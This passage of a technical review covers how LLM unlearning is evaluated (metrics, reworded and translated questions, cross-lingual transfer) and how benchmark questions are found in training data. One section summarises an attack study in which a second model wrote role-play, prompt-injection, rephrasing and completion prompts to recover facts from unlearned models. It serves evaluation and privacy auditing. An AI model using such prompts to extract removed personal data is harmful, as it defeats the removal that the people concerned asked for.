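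Both scores match exact words, but under Extraction Strength a model gets no credit for the template if it then gets the fact wrong. This works because the fact comes at the end, as it often does in English answers to such questions. If the sentence began with "Historical fiction", the tester would reveal the fact by supplying the first two words, and a model that knew only the template could score 0.71.

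The most faithful metric in the comparison was the Truth Ratio. It compares the probability that the model gives to a paraphrase of the correct answer with the probability of a false answer of similar structure:

Truth Ratio = p(correct) / ( p(correct) + p(false) )

Since both answers share a template, the template largely cancels out. It was less robust, however, and came third overall.

### The two later comparisons

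Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the exercise in May 2026 with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models. They also changed the robustness formulas. Quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE whatever the model knows, and under the original formula such a drop costs the metric nothing. The new formulas penalize a change in either direction. For relearning, with Δ as the gain in score,

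R = 1 − |Δ_unlearned − Δ_retrained| / ( |Δ_unlearned| + |Δ_retrained| )

If the retrained model gains 0.10 and the unlearned model gains 0.02, the original formula gives 1 and the new one gives 0.33. If one model gains and the other loses, the new formula gives 0.

| Metric | Faithfulness, 2025 | Robustness, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Robustness, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.891 | 0.859 |
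| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.947 | 0.379 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.722 | 0.333 |
| ROUGE on paraphrased data | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.832 | 0.119 |

Extraction Strength was again the best of the metrics that use only a model's output. Two scores computed from the model's internal states did better, including the one Lee and colleagues propose.

With paraphrased data, ROUGE better distinguished models that had the knowledge from those that didn't, and its faithfulness rose from 0.722 to 0.832. But its robustness fell from 0.333 to 0.119, so it scored worse overall. The drop in robustness came entirely from relearning, where the score fell from 0.203 to 0.064. Under quantization, the paraphrased version was slightly more stable.

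Paraphrasing does not necessarily make a test fragile. In the 2025 comparison, on the same benchmark and with the same size of Llama model, it lowered robustness by only 0.03. The two studies used different collections of unlearned models, but the new formula probably explains much of the difference. It penalizes a metric when the unlearned model relearns more slowly than the retrained one, or when the two scores move in opposite directions. The original formula had no penalty for the first case.

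A third comparison covers models that take images as well as text. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 metrics in October 2026, and BLEU had the highest combined score for faithfulness and robustness. The most faithful metric was the KS-Test, a statistical test of whether two sets of scores have the same distribution, but it did less well on robustness. BLEU's first place therefore doesn't mean that counting shared runs of words is the best way to detect remaining knowledge.

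### Do string scores beat semantic ones?

In the two comparisons on text models, Extraction Strength beat ROUGE, several measures of probability, and tests for whether a text was in the training data. Neither comparison included an LLM judge, an entailment model or an embedding score, and nobody has shown elsewhere that Extraction Strength beats a judge.

Faithfulness in this sense also concerns how a metric ranks models. A metric that overrated every model by the same amount would still get a perfect score, and one that misjudged many single answers could do well if its mistakes averaged out over 400 questions. That may be enough for a researcher comparing unlearning methods, but someone deciding whether a model still reveals a particular person's address needs to know how often the scorer is wrong about a single answer, which these tests don't measure.

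A judge would probably do no better than ROUGE at detecting a fact that the model still holds but has learned not to state, because both score only what the model writes when asked a question. Extraction Strength supplies part of the true answer and checks whether the model produces the rest, and probability scores don't depend on what the model writes. This may explain their greater robustness better than the difference between matching words and matching meaning does. These methods need access that outsiders testing a commercial system often lack.

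The missing comparison would not require much computation. Dorna and colleagues have published their models, and a judge would need to give 24,000 verdicts on short answers to cover all 60 models in the faithfulness test.

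## Asking about unlearned material in other words and languages

Even a perfect scorer misses knowledge that the questions don't elicit. To find it, testers need to reword the questions, translate them or build them into an attack. A tester who changes the questions and the scorer at the same time can't tell which change altered the result.

### Rewording the question and changing the scorer

Choi, Yang and Park (2026) report results for each change separately in *SAUL*. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and TOFU's smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two invented authors. They asked each question in its original wording and in one paraphrase, and scored the answers with ROUGE-L recall and with GPT-5.1 as a judge. PDU and BLUR are earlier unlearning methods, and SAUL is the method the paper introduces.

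| Model | ROUGE-L, original | ROUGE-L, reworded | Judge, original | Judge, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.87 | 0.44 | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| BLUR | 0.28 | 0.44 | 36.0% | 49.0% |
| PDU | 0.17 | 0.34 | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| SAUL | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1% or less | 1.5% |

PDU's judge score is about a tenth of the score before unlearning on the original questions, and nearly three quarters of it on the paraphrases. The raw increase of 28 points understates this change, because the model before unlearning scores much lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. BLUR's score on the paraphrases is almost the same as before unlearning. ROUGE-L shows the same pattern, so a tester who had replaced ROUGE-L with a judge but kept the original questions would still have missed most of what PDU failed to remove.

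PDU's result doesn't hold for forget sets of every size. On this small one, PDU never reached the level of forgetting that Choi and colleagues chose for a fair comparison. It did reach that level on forget10, where rewording the questions raised its judge score only from 0.9% to 1.3%. The comparison also lacks a model retrained without the forget set, so some of the correct answers could be guesses.

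### Writing and checking the paraphrases

Choi and colleagues had a GPT model write one paraphrase for each of 1,017 TOFU questions. They told it to keep the meaning, the correct answer and the type of question, but to change the sentence structure and copy no more than three consecutive words. It also had to avoid replacing a concept such as "genre" with a related one. They used the paraphrases only for testing, so the results could show whether forgetting extends to wordings that the unlearning method had not trained on.

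They then compared each paraphrase with its original. A good paraphrase has low word overlap and high embedding similarity. Word overlap averaged 0.205 by BLEU and 0.499 by ROUGE-L F1, and the cosine similarity of the embeddings averaged 0.929. Overlap can't fall to zero because names have to stay. For example, "Where would you find the Eiffel Tower?" became "In which location is the Eiffel Tower situated?" The two questions have seven and eight words and share three in order, which gives a ROUGE-L F1 of 6/15, or 0.40.

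These averages don't show that every paraphrase still has the same answer. Of the three pairs that Choi and colleagues print as examples, two look faulty. One paraphrase turns the birth date 05/11/1991 into May 11, but September 8 appears as 08/09 in another TOFU question, so the original date may well be November 5. The other asks how an author classifies "herself" regarding gender, which gives a hint that wasn't in the original question. Either change would barely affect an embedding model's similarity score. A person or a judge model therefore has to read each pair and check that the answer is still the same and that the new wording doesn't give any of it away.

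In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by recording each fact before generating questions about it. Each record specifies the relation, the expected answer and its type, and a model uses it to write one main question and three rewordings. A second model reviews the questions, and people settle the doubtful cases. The record also helps prevent a common translation error, in which "which city" becomes "where" and a country becomes an acceptable answer.

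The type of rewording also affects how accessible an unlearned answer is. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, sorted rewordings of TOFU questions into 24 types, such as changes of word order or from active to passive. Changing the modal verb left the correct answer most accessible after unlearning in all three model families tested. In one example, a model gave the correct name an average probability of 0.83 per token after a direct request and 0.62 after a question with its parts reordered. A tester who tries only one paraphrase could therefore miss an answer that another would reveal.

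### Average or worst case

A tester who asks each question in several wordings has to decide how to combine the scores. Shao and colleagues average them for each fact because they regard failure on one wording as weak evidence of forgetting. Singh and colleagues' standard instead uses the worst case, requiring the model to fail on every wording. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) follow that standard in *Learning What to Forget*.

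Suppose a tester has 40 facts with four wordings each, and the model reveals 10 of the facts, each under only one wording. The average leak rate is 10 answers out of 160, or 6.25%, while the worst-case rate is 10 facts out of 40, or 25%. The average is suited to describing typical use, since someone who asks about one of these facts in a randomly chosen wording will get it about 6% of the time. It also suits comparisons between methods, because one odd paraphrase can't change it much. The worst-case rate matters when a person has asked for their data to be removed, because it counts a fact as removed only if none of the tested wordings revealed it.

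Each added wording gives the model another chance at a lucky guess, which raises the worst-case rate, just as repeated sampling does. The retrained model therefore has to be tested with the same wordings and scored by the same rule.

Neither score covers prompts designed to extract the answer. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) proposes three levels of testing: the original questions, rewordings with the same meaning (such as paraphrases and translations), and deliberate attempts to recover the unlearned material. A model can pass one level and fail the next, so a report should name the levels tested.

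### Attacking models that appear to have forgotten

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested the third level. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TOFU, applied four unlearning methods to the same two-author forget set, and attacked the resulting models. A second model wrote the attack prompts and revised those that failed. The prompts used role-playing, prompt injection, rephrasing or knowledge routing, which asks the model to complete a partly written text. A judge model trained on TOFU scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

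| Model | Forget Quality | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | not reported | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

TOFU's standard measure of success, Forget Quality, is the p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model's Truth Ratios with those of a model trained without the forget set. A value near 1 means the test found no clear difference, though with 40 questions it could miss a moderate one. SimNPO's forgetting was almost perfect by this measure, but three quarters of the attacks on it succeeded.

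The two columns differ in their scorers as well as their prompts, so the gap between them does not by itself show that clever prompts recovered what plain questions could not. Forget Quality depends on the probabilities of prepared answers, while the judge scores what the model writes. Prompt injection was the most successful category, at about 87%, but the "direct" prompts, which mostly just ask the question, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Much of the gap may therefore come from the change of scorer. Asking the models the original questions once, without revisions, and scoring the replies with the same judge would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the scorer.

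Gupta and colleagues also don't report an attack on a model trained without the forget set. Some successes must be guesses. Their main example is SimNPO's correct answer that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which can almost be guessed from the surname. The judge also makes mistakes in both directions, and its threshold of 0.2 is low. Other replies are much better evidence of retained knowledge. For example, an AltPO model named the same author's literary prize, the Prix Goncourt, in the exact words of the reference answer. The attacks clearly recovered some forgotten material, but we can't tell from the success rates what share of the facts the models still hold.

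### The zeros in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them of the four unlearned models without any attack. Of 1,116 answers, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, 2.5% to 5% in French and 2.5% in Chinese. It was zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese for every method. They conclude that translated questions expose much less than English attacks do.

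This time the scorer was ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.3. Neither the paper nor its appendix states whether anyone translated the answers into English before scoring, or what language the reference answers were in, so we can't conclude from the zeros that the material was forgotten.

Suppose the program compared untranslated answers with the English reference, "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." A correct answer in Arabic script would share no words with it and score zero. A wrong German answer, "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wurde in Paris geboren", shares the three-part name and the word "in". Its recall is 4/9 and its F1 is 8/16, so it would count as a leak by either measure. Under this rule, the leak rate would partly measure how closely a language's spelling resembles English, and one would expect the order seen in the results, with German first and three non-Latin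 scripts last.

Reference answers in the same language might not have helped. By default, Google's widely used ROUGE program discards everything except unaccented Latin letters and digits, so nothing remains of an answer in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese script. Gupta and colleagues don't say which program they used. The translations were probably adequate, since 279 of the 280 questions passed a check that translated them back into English, but the check covered only the questions.

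Gupta and colleagues caution that the 2.95% and the attack success rates aren't directly equivalent. The two tests differ in language, scorer and whether they use attacks, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

### How far forgetting carries between languages

Other studies from 2026 used scorers better suited to multiple languages. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into four languages and scored answers with a multilingual entailment model, whose judgments native speakers checked on 50 examples per language. They taught a Qwen2.5 7B model the facts in one language, then trained it in the same or another language to reply that it didn't know. The table shows how many points the model's score fell on questions in the language in which it had learned the facts.

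| Learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning works in the language used for it but carries over only partly, if at all, to others. Unlearning in English removed 55 points from facts learned in Turkish, but unlearning in Turkish removed only 16 from facts learned in English. Xiang and colleagues suggest that languages with more pretraining data, which they take to be English and Chinese, have more influence on the others. The English results support this, but unlearning in Chinese was among the least effective at removing facts learned in other languages.

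Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, likewise found that forgetting transfers better from English than towards it. In their later paper, a Llama 3 model unlearned in English passed TOFU's criterion (a Forget Quality above 0.1) in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi (written in Latin letters), but failed in Hindi's native script. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, because human reviewers approved 96.5% of the native-script Hindi samples and 94.25% of the romanized ones. A failure on this criterion shows only that the unlearned model differs from the reference model, which could be due to a leak or to unlearning having damaged the model's Hindi.

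Skow and colleagues changed only the script of Hindi questions and kept the answers in native script. In one example, unlearning with romanized questions reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was romanized, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in native script. Unlearning with native-script questions likewise had little effect on romanized ones. Testing Hindi questions in one script therefore doesn't show whether unlearning worked in the other.

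Their benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script, and it also separates the language of the question from the language of the answer. Let p be the average probability that a model gives the correct answer. The share of the original knowledge that remains is

R = (p_unlearned − p_retrained) / (p_before − p_retrained)

so 0 matches a model that never saw the forget set and 1 matches the model before unlearning. If p is 0.60 before unlearning, 0.25 after it and 0.10 for the retrained model, R is 0.15/0.50, or 30%, and unlearning has removed 70%. To make methods comparable, Skow and colleagues stopped each run once it had removed about 95% in the language used for unlearning.

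| Method | Removed, same language throughout | Removed, question in another language | Removed, question and answer in another language | Left in the worst language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

Changing only the language of the question recovered little of the unlearned material. For SimNPO and RMU, also changing the language of the answer recovered considerably more. GradDiff's 110.5% means it pushed the probability of correct answers below the retrained model's level. Unlearning worked less well in some languages than on average, and in one language three quarters of the original access remained after RMU.

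Shao and colleagues also tested requests to suppress a fact in one language only, where transfer to other languages is unwanted. Across ten languages and six methods, forgetting was incomplete when it was meant to cover every language, and it spread to others when it was meant for only one. Their main comparison used exact match, ROUGE-L and a multilingual embedding model rather than an LLM judge, because a judge's strictness may vary with the language.

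### Missing knowledge or inability to answer

A wrong answer in another language can mean that the model has lost the fact, that it never connected the fact with that language, or that it can't produce the answer in that language. The first check is to ask the same questions before unlearning. Xiang and colleagues' model scored 93 in English on facts it had learned in English, but only 10 to 15 in the other four languages. Unlearning could not lower scores of 10 to 15 by much, so its effect would be hard to measure in those languages.

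R is unreliable in such cases. If p is 0.12 before unlearning, 0.11 after it and 0.10 for the retrained model, R is 50%, although unlearning lowered p by only 0.01. Skow and colleagues count a model as having enough access in a language only if p is at least 0.10 and fine-tuning raised it by at least 0.05. On average, about half of the other languages met this standard when both question and answer were in that language. For the Llama model, 29.6% did.

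A second check is to ask a question in one language and request the answer in the language the model learned the facts in. When Xiang and colleagues asked questions in German and requested answers in English, the score before unlearning rose from 11 to 72. The model could process the German questions and retrieve the facts, but it had failed to produce them in German. With Chinese, Russian and Turkish questions, the score rose by 27 to 30 points. If a model fails to answer in German after unlearning but succeeds when asked to reply in English, unlearning has not removed the fact.

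A third check is to ask about retained facts in German. If the model can no longer answer these questions, or replies with gibberish or in the wrong language, unlearning has damaged its German. A low score on the forget set in German then doesn't show that the model selectively forgot the material.

Results are less ambiguous when a model has learned the facts in every tested language. Skow and colleagues taught a Llama model facts in six languages, including Arabic and Japanese. Before unlearning, the model could recover at least 90% of the facts in each language. After they unlearned the facts in three of the languages, an LLM judge classified 28.5% of answers across all six as still revealing the fact in full.

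Gupta and colleagues used the same Llama model but taught it the facts only in English, and they report no pre-unlearning scores in other languages. Their zeros in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese could therefore be due to the scorer, to forgetting, or to the model never having been able to state the facts in those languages. Asking the model the 279 translated questions before unlearning, and scoring its replies with a method that works in each language, would narrow down the cause.

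## Searching training data for benchmark questions

A developer who has the training data can search it for benchmark questions and delete the documents that contain them before training. This process, called decontamination, nearly always relies on string matching. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed what nine model releases, from GPT-3 onward, disclose about it. Eight describe only string matching, and the ninth, Gemini 2.5, mentions a semantic check without explaining it.

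### The procedure

Decontamination usually has five steps:

1. Normalize the benchmark and the training text in the same way, for example by lower-casing both and removing punctuation, and split them into tokens.
2. Choose n, the number of consecutive tokens that counts as a match.
3. Index the benchmark by listing every n-gram it contains, along with the question each one comes from.
4. Look up the n-grams of each training document in this index.
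5. Score the overlap and delete documents that reach a threshold.

Developers usually index the benchmark rather than the corpus because the benchmark is small enough to keep in memory. The search program then reads each training document only once.

The n-gram sizes among the nine releases range from 10 to 20. OpenAI looked for shared 13-grams for GPT-3 in 2020 and for shared substrings of 50 characters, or eight to nine English words, for GPT-4 in 2023.

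*K2-Horizon* (November 2026) scores training documents by their overlap with benchmark items. It splits each item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage. When a document contains one of the item's 8-grams (sequences of 8 tokens), it extends the match token by token and scores the overlap. Rare n-grams add more to the score, and a short item needs a closer match than a long one. A document that contains the question but not the answer scores lower than one that contains both. It deletes every document that scores 0.85 or higher.

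They scanned for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 whose results they report. In their main count, this removed 88,625 documents. In the most contaminated dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched. About 87% of the matches scored at least 0.95, so most were near-exact copies.

The developers say that this search misses paraphrases and translations. This is a serious gap because their corpus includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. A model that rewrites a web page containing a test question may also reword the question, and the search will then miss it.

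### What a smaller n finds and what it costs

MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes the task "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere." The table shows how many of its word n-grams also occur in each of four possible training texts. The task has ten words, so it contains six 5-grams, three 8-grams and no 13-grams.

| Training text | Same task? | Shared 5-grams | Shared 8-grams |
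| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical copy | yes | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| "Write a Python function to find the volume of a sphere" | yes | 4 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| "Write a function to find the volume of a cone" | no | 5 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| "Given the radius, compute how much space a ball encloses" | yes | 0 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The question has fewer than 13 words and only 48 characters, so neither the 13-gram rule nor the 50-character rule can detect even the identical copy unless the match includes the solution or other surrounding text. An n-gram rule with a smaller n can detect it, and can also detect copies with small edits. If one word in every ten is changed in a longer text, no 13-gram matches, but the unchanged runs of nine words still contain matching 8-grams.

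The drawback is more false positives. At both n = 5 and n = 8, the question about the cone shares more n-grams with the benchmark than the lightly edited copy does. The phrase "Write a function to find" also occurs in many other exercises. Giving more weight to rare n-grams helps, because the ones that include "sphere" are more distinctive. The developers of *K2-Horizon* also raised n from their tool's default of 5 to 8 so that a match would need a longer overlap. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, a 5-gram filter deleted about 31% of the training tokens.

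No useful value of n finds the last text in the table, which shares only "the" and "a" with the question.

### Common phrases and partial matches

In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) machine-translated English web pages into 36 languages to create training data, and checked the English originals for n-grams of 8 to 13 tokens from benchmarks. To exclude stock phrases, they counted a match only if the n-gram occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus. This rule could also miss a test question that ten websites had copied.

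The check flagged 34,969 of about 155 million documents, or 0.02%. (The paper gives 0.0002%, which is apparently the fraction 0.0002 with a percent sign added.) Two thirds of the matches were with BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, so many of these documents may contain the passage but not the question.

Idahl and colleagues left the flagged documents in the published corpus after training a small model with and without them and finding no consistent difference on five benchmarks. BoolQ, the benchmark with the most matches, was not one of the five, so the experiment could not show any effect on it. The translations also make the flagged material harder to find, because an English n-gram search no longer matches it. Searching with a translated benchmark may not help either, since two translations of the same question can use different words.

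Another approach is to measure how much of a question occurs in the corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, take a 50-character substring starting at each word of a question and calculate

η = substrings found in the corpus / all substrings of the question

They call a question clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between. A question of 230 characters has about 30 such substrings. If a web page reproduces the question with one word changed in the middle, about nine of the substrings no longer match, which lowers η to about 70% and makes the question suspicious instead of dirty. A difference in capitalization has the same effect, because the search is case-sensitive.

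Xu and colleagues index the corpus instead of the benchmark, which takes much more computation at first but lets anyone check a new benchmark later. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte web corpus, they classified 27.7% of sampled questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, as dirty. An LLM judge found that 82.6% of all the dirty items in that corpus appeared with the correct answer and in the benchmark's format. About 1% were false positives, usually very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a line in an unrelated list of English sentences.

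They classified at most 1.4% of MBPP questions as dirty in any of the four corpora they compared. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a different corpus by meaning and found duplicates of every MBPP question.

### Searching Olmo 3's data by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had already decontaminated the data with a 13-gram method. The search covered a 1% sample of each of two pretraining datasets and all of three post-training datasets, which contain example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and prompts for reinforcement learning. The sample kept the original proportions of the sources. The researchers split the text into chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens and turned each chunk into a vector with an 8-billion-parameter embedding model.

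For each benchmark question, they calculated its cosine similarity to every chunk and kept the closest 0.1% in each dataset. From these they took either the 100 closest chunks or a random 100, which gave up to 500 pairs per question for the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to categorize. It counted a pair as a duplicate if the two tasks were the same, or if the training task was more general and solving it would also solve the test question. A training task that covered only part of the test question didn't count. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then reviewed the pairs Flash had accepted.

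The search found at least one duplicate in the training data for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The result also depends on how many candidates the judge reads, since the single closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the corpus and the judge missed some real duplicates. But the judge also has more chances to make a false match when it reads many candidates, just as a judge does when an unlearning test samples many answers. If it wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, with independent errors, it would accept at least one of 500 unrelated candidates for 99% of questions. The second review makes false matches less likely, but the figures are lower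 bounds only if it removed nearly all of them.

The search found no duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set in the reinforcement learning data. A simple string search against this benchmark would have found those copies, and the Olmo team has since fixed the error. A developer should therefore run the exact search on every dataset before computing embeddings.

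### How many duplicates string filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how many of the confirmed pairs existing decontamination methods would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4: 50-character substrings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
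| MinHash and 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, cosine of at least 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

MinHash quickly estimates how much two documents overlap. The Claude procedure includes a 20-gram search, which requires a longer match than the other n-gram methods. No method removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs from either benchmark.

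These percentages understate what the filters would remove from raw web data, because the pairs come from a corpus that had already been through an n-gram filter, which would have deleted many of the easiest matches. The table therefore shows how few additional matches any of these string filters would remove if used as a second filter.

The filters also missed copies that were almost word for word. Spiesberger and colleagues classified 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs as near-verbatim restatements. Even if everything the 50-character rule removed was a near-verbatim restatement, the rule found fewer than half of them.

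### Similarity thresholds

The second stage, the judge, is necessary because a high cosine similarity doesn't show that two tasks are the same. Spiesberger and colleagues calculated the share of judged pairs that were duplicates at different levels of similarity:

| Cosine similarity | Share that are duplicates |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 0.35 | under 1% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | rises steeply |
| Above 0.8 | 60–85% |

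If a developer deleted everything scoring above 0.8 without a judge, 15% to 40% of the deletions would be mistakes, and many duplicates with lower scores would stay in the data. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a cutoff of 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical compromise. A low cutoff does less harm when a judge then checks the candidates, because each false candidate adds only one more judgment.

These values apply only to their embedding model and to programming problems. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, 2025) used a different embedding model to check public post-training datasets against general and cybersecurity benchmarks. They first looked for exact copies, and for items with more than half of their tokens in an overlapping text, using 8-grams. They then retrieved pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95, assuming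 that exact matching had already caught anything above 0.95. Finally, an LLM judge checked a subset of the pairs.

The upper limit leaves a small gap. A short question and a copy that differs by one word in the middle can have a similarity above 0.95 without matching exactly or sharing eight consecutive tokens, so none of the three searches would find the copy.

The lower limit let in far too many pairs, so they raised it to 0.8. Texts about security tend to have similar embeddings because they share a specialized vocabulary. In one pair with a similarity above 0.75, the benchmark question was about the security risk of comparing strings with "==", while the training text explained the difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript. The table shows the share of each benchmark that each method flagged.

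| Benchmark and training dataset | Exact match | 8-gram overlap | Embedding | Embedding and judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school math) in Tülu 3 | 0% | 0.15% | 82.99% | 4.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) in Tülu 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 46.3% |
| CyberMetric-500 (security) in Tülu 3 | 0% | 0% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| CTIBench-RCM (security) in Primus-Reasoning | 83.1% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 74.9% |

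83% of GSM8K appears to be in Tülu 3 by embedding similarity alone, but the judge confirmed only 4.4%. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since the judge did not read every pair. For HumanEval, the judge confirmed matches for nearly half of the benchmark, although neither string method found any. The last row is a useful check on the methods because Primus-Reasoning was openly built from CTIBench tasks. All four methods detected the overlap.

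### The computing cost

Embedding the corpus takes the most computation in the first stage. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes for exact search in 50 days on one machine without GPUs. At the speed Spiesberger and colleagues report for their search, embedding the same amount of text would take about a year on eight H100 GPUs.

Comparing vectors is much faster than having a judge read every pair. For the two programming benchmarks, 725 questions and about 350 million chunks make roughly 250 billion pairs. That is too many for a judge to read, but each vector comparison is only a short calculation. Limiting the judge to 500 candidates per question reduces its work by a factor of about 700,000. To lower the cost further, Spiesberger and colleagues trained two open models to reproduce the judge's labels.

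Some developers already have an index that could be used for the first stage. *K2-Horizon* embedded 994 million of its documents, split into 4 billion passages, to find source material for synthetic text. One machine with eight GPUs processes about 19 queries per second, so it could retrieve candidates for all 14,042 MMLU test questions in about 12 minutes. At 100 candidates per question, a judge would then have to read 1.4 million question-passage pairs. The index covers only part of the training data, and *K2-Horizon* doesn't report using it for decontamination.

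### Contamination or ordinary teaching material?

The finding that every MBPP problem has a duplicate in the training data depends on how a duplicate is defined. Spiesberger and colleagues count any training item that would teach a model to solve the test item, even if it is not a paraphrase. In one of their examples, the MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3]. The matching training text is a function that does the same thing by a different method. It calls itself on each inner list, while MBPP's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists.

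Flattening a list is a standard exercise for beginners, so whoever wrote the training text probably set the same task without having seen MBPP.

Still, the match affects what the score means. A model that has practiced this exercise has an unfair advantage if MBPP is meant to measure whether models can solve unfamiliar problems, but practice is a legitimate way to learn if the aim is to test routine programming. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may want to train models on every common task, but argue that those who do should say so, because readers of benchmark results usually assume that the test questions are new to the model.

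Their evidence for the broad definition is that finetuning on duplicates raised scores in several experiments, while finetuning on merely similar texts generally did not. But the pairs they found vary widely:

| Relation of the training text to the test question | CodeForces | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-verbatim restatement | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
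| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite version of the same problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the first four rows describe the same problem in another form. They account for 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. If only these pairs counted as duplicates, the share of test questions with a duplicate might not fall as sharply as the number of pairs, because one question can have many duplicates and needs only one restatement to count. Spiesberger and colleagues don't report the share under this narrower definition.

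Some of the broader matches are doubtful even under their own definition. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both if each 0 is counted as +1 and each 1 as −1. Realizing this is arguably the hardest part of the test problem, and the training text does not supply it. The second judge's instructions allow such matches because they require the training text to provide important insight into only "a major part" of the test problem.

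A duplicate can also contain a wrong solution. One match for the sphere problem is a function, apparently written in C, that multiplies by (4/3). In C, dividing the integer 4 by 3 gives 1, so the function returns the wrong volume. A model that learned this code and used it in C would fail the problem, even though the task is the same.

The definition of a duplicate matters most when a developer decides what to delete. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP problem. At that rate, Olmo 3's 2 million example conversations would contain about 800 duplicates of a typical problem. Deleting the duplicates of all 257 problems could remove up to 10% of the conversations, though fewer if some match several problems. A model trained on the rest would have far fewer examples of basic programming to learn from. For such common exercises,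 a developer could instead delete only the near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations, and publish the number of broader matches alongside the benchmark score.

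## Measuring what reworded test questions do to benchmark scores

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, and people with access may disagree about what counts as a duplicate. Both groups can instead measure the effect of contamination on scores. One way is to train a model on reworded test questions and see how much its score rises. Another is to compare a finished model's score on the published questions with its score on new versions of them.

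### Training on half of a benchmark

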